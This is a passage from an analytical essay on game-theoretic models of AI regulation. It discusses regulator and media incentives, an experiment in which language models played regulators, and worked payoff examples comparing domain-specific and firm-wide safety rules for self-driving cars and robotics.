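In the models above, punishment follows a violation automatically. *Trust or Check?* likewise fixes the strength of punishment in advance, and weak punishment lets unsafe developers persist or even dominate. Real regulators have budgets and interests of their own, and may decide that enforcement isn't worth the effort.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators as three populations, whose members copy successful peers within their own population. Users choose whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers whether to comply with the rules, and regulators whether to enforce them.

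In the basic version, a regulator gets the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules, but enforcement costs money. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and developers stop complying, however severe the official penalty. Users keep adopting the technology only if an unsafe system still has some value to them.

Alalawi and colleagues modeled paying regulators for each unsafe developer they caught. This encourages enforcement only while there are unsafe developers to catch. In some runs it led to an endless cycle in which enforcement made developers safe, regulators then enforced less, and unsafe development returned.

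Letting users see the regulators' records worked better. Suppose users adopt AI only when the regulator enforces the rules, and a regulator receives a payoff of 4 when they adopt. If enforcement costs 0.5 and developers comply, an enforcing regulator keeps 3.5 and a lax one gets nothing. If enforcement costs 5, the enforcing regulator loses 1, and the scheme fails. The scheme can also reduce adoption when unsafe AI would have been somewhat useful.

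Enforcement will probably cost more for humanoid robots than for self-driving cars, because there is less public data about robots. The same law could therefore work for a firm's cars but have little effect on its robots. The model has only one domain, so this is an inference.

*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) also treats government regulators as players with a choice. When rewards and penalties were weak, all 64 starting mixes that the researchers tried ended with companies, users and regulators not cooperating. Strong rewards and penalties could bring all three to cooperate.

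The media can do some of the regulator's work. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) added commentators, who investigate either developers or regulators, as a fourth population. Accurate reports on developers led to safe development even without effective regulators, because users could avoid unsafe products. Reports on regulators gave them a reason to do their job but didn't replace regulation.

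Commentators also need a reason to investigate. Suppose an uninformed recommendation is wrong half the time, a wrong one lowers a commentator's reputation by 1, and all users follow the recommendations. An investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile if a correct recommendation brings any reputational benefit. If it costs 5, the benefit must exceed 9. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) similarly finds that safe development does not spread when media information is unreliable, or when access to the media or safety costs too much.

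In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two older language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play users, developers and regulators. The agents trusted and cooperated less than the evolutionary model predicted, and making trust depend on the regulator's record sometimes worsened the outcome. The two language models also behaved differently from each other, so the experiment is weak evidence of how real regulators would act.

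### One rule for each domain or one for the whole firm?

The models give the clearest support to separate rules when risks differ. Take two early races with stakes of 100 each, a setback probability of 0.6 in driving and 0.1 in robotics, and a speed advantage of 1.5. Leaving out ordinary earnings, two companies that act alike each expect:

| Conduct | Driving | Robotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
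| **UNSAFE in both** | 30 | 67.5 | 97.5 |
| **SAFE in both** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **SAFE in driving only** | 50 | 67.5 | 117.5 |

Requiring a firm to be safe in every domain barely improves on having no rule, because the loss in robotics cancels most of the gain in driving. Voluntary commitments made separately for each domain could reach the best outcome even if regulators didn't know the risk in either one, since companies would commit to safety in driving and refuse in robotics. If companies could only commit for the whole firm, they would commit in both domains and lose the gain from faster work on robots.

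Separate rules lose their advantage once outsiders lose more than about 2.3 times as much as the developer in a robotics disaster, because SAFE is then better overall in robotics too. In that case, a common rule for both domains does no harm and may be simpler to enforce.

If a company has a single safety policy, its choice depends on the average risk, weighted by the stakes, and a rule in one domain can change its conduct in both. Suppose the risks are 0.9 in driving and 0.5 in robotics, again with equal stakes. Without a rule, imitation favours UNSAFE. If a regulator cuts the speed of unsafe driving work from 1.5 to 0.5, a safe company earns 200 in total against one safe and one unsafe rival, and an unsafe company earns 115. SAFE then spreads in robotics as well, although the robotics rules haven't changed.

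This could help a regulator with authority over only one domain, but it can also spread over-regulation. With a robotics risk of 0.2, the driving rule would still push companies towards SAFE in both domains, even though they would earn more from unsafe work on robots.

Firm-wide penalties make it easier to deter a company with several businesses. Suppose driving and robotics have equal stakes, driving has a setback probability of 0.4, setbacks affect only their own domain, and the rival is SAFE in both domains. If a company caught cutting corners in driving loses only its driving gains, the chance of detection must be above 44% to deter it. If it loses its robotics gains too, the chance of detection only has to be above 29%.

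A driving specialist has no robotics gains to lose, so deterring it would still require a 44% chance of detection. At 35%, firm-wide penalties would deter the two-domain company but not the specialist, which could cut corners on safety and win the driving prize. Regulators would therefore have to watch specialists more closely or punish them in some other way.

Penalizing a whole firm also does more harm when the penalty is a mistake. The models in which UNSAFE play is punished assume that the punisher can tell an accident from a shortcut. When the evidence is ambiguous, restricting the product that failed seems a better first response than banning everything the firm makes.

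Regulators have a stronger reason to look beyond individual domains when those domains share technology. If a company cuts corners in driving and uses the resulting technology to lead in robotics, a robotics regulator may find that all of the company's robotics work is safe. Punishing UNSAFE in robotics doesn't remove a lead that came from driving. A safety floor on the shared model would address the source of the problem, and Laufer and colleagues' results suggest combining it with floors on the products. Their model has no race, so it can't show how high those floors should be when the first company to succeed wins a large prize.

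A firm-wide rule might also focus on the largest companies, much as the network simulations placed committed safe teams at hubs. But a company that is a hub in driving can be new to robotics. The published simulations don't show whether the company's commitment to safety in both domains would influence robot makers that don't compete with it in cars.

The models also leave out how firms would rearrange their work in response. A strict rule in driving might lead a company to move engineers into robotics and intensify the race there. Han and colleagues observe in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that few studies have tried to quantify the effects of AI regulation. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. Alalawi and colleagues suggest modelling countries as loosely connected islands, where developers choose between regulators and regulators copy the more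 successful islands. Such a model would also need separate domains, since a company could develop its cars under one country's rules and its robots under another's.
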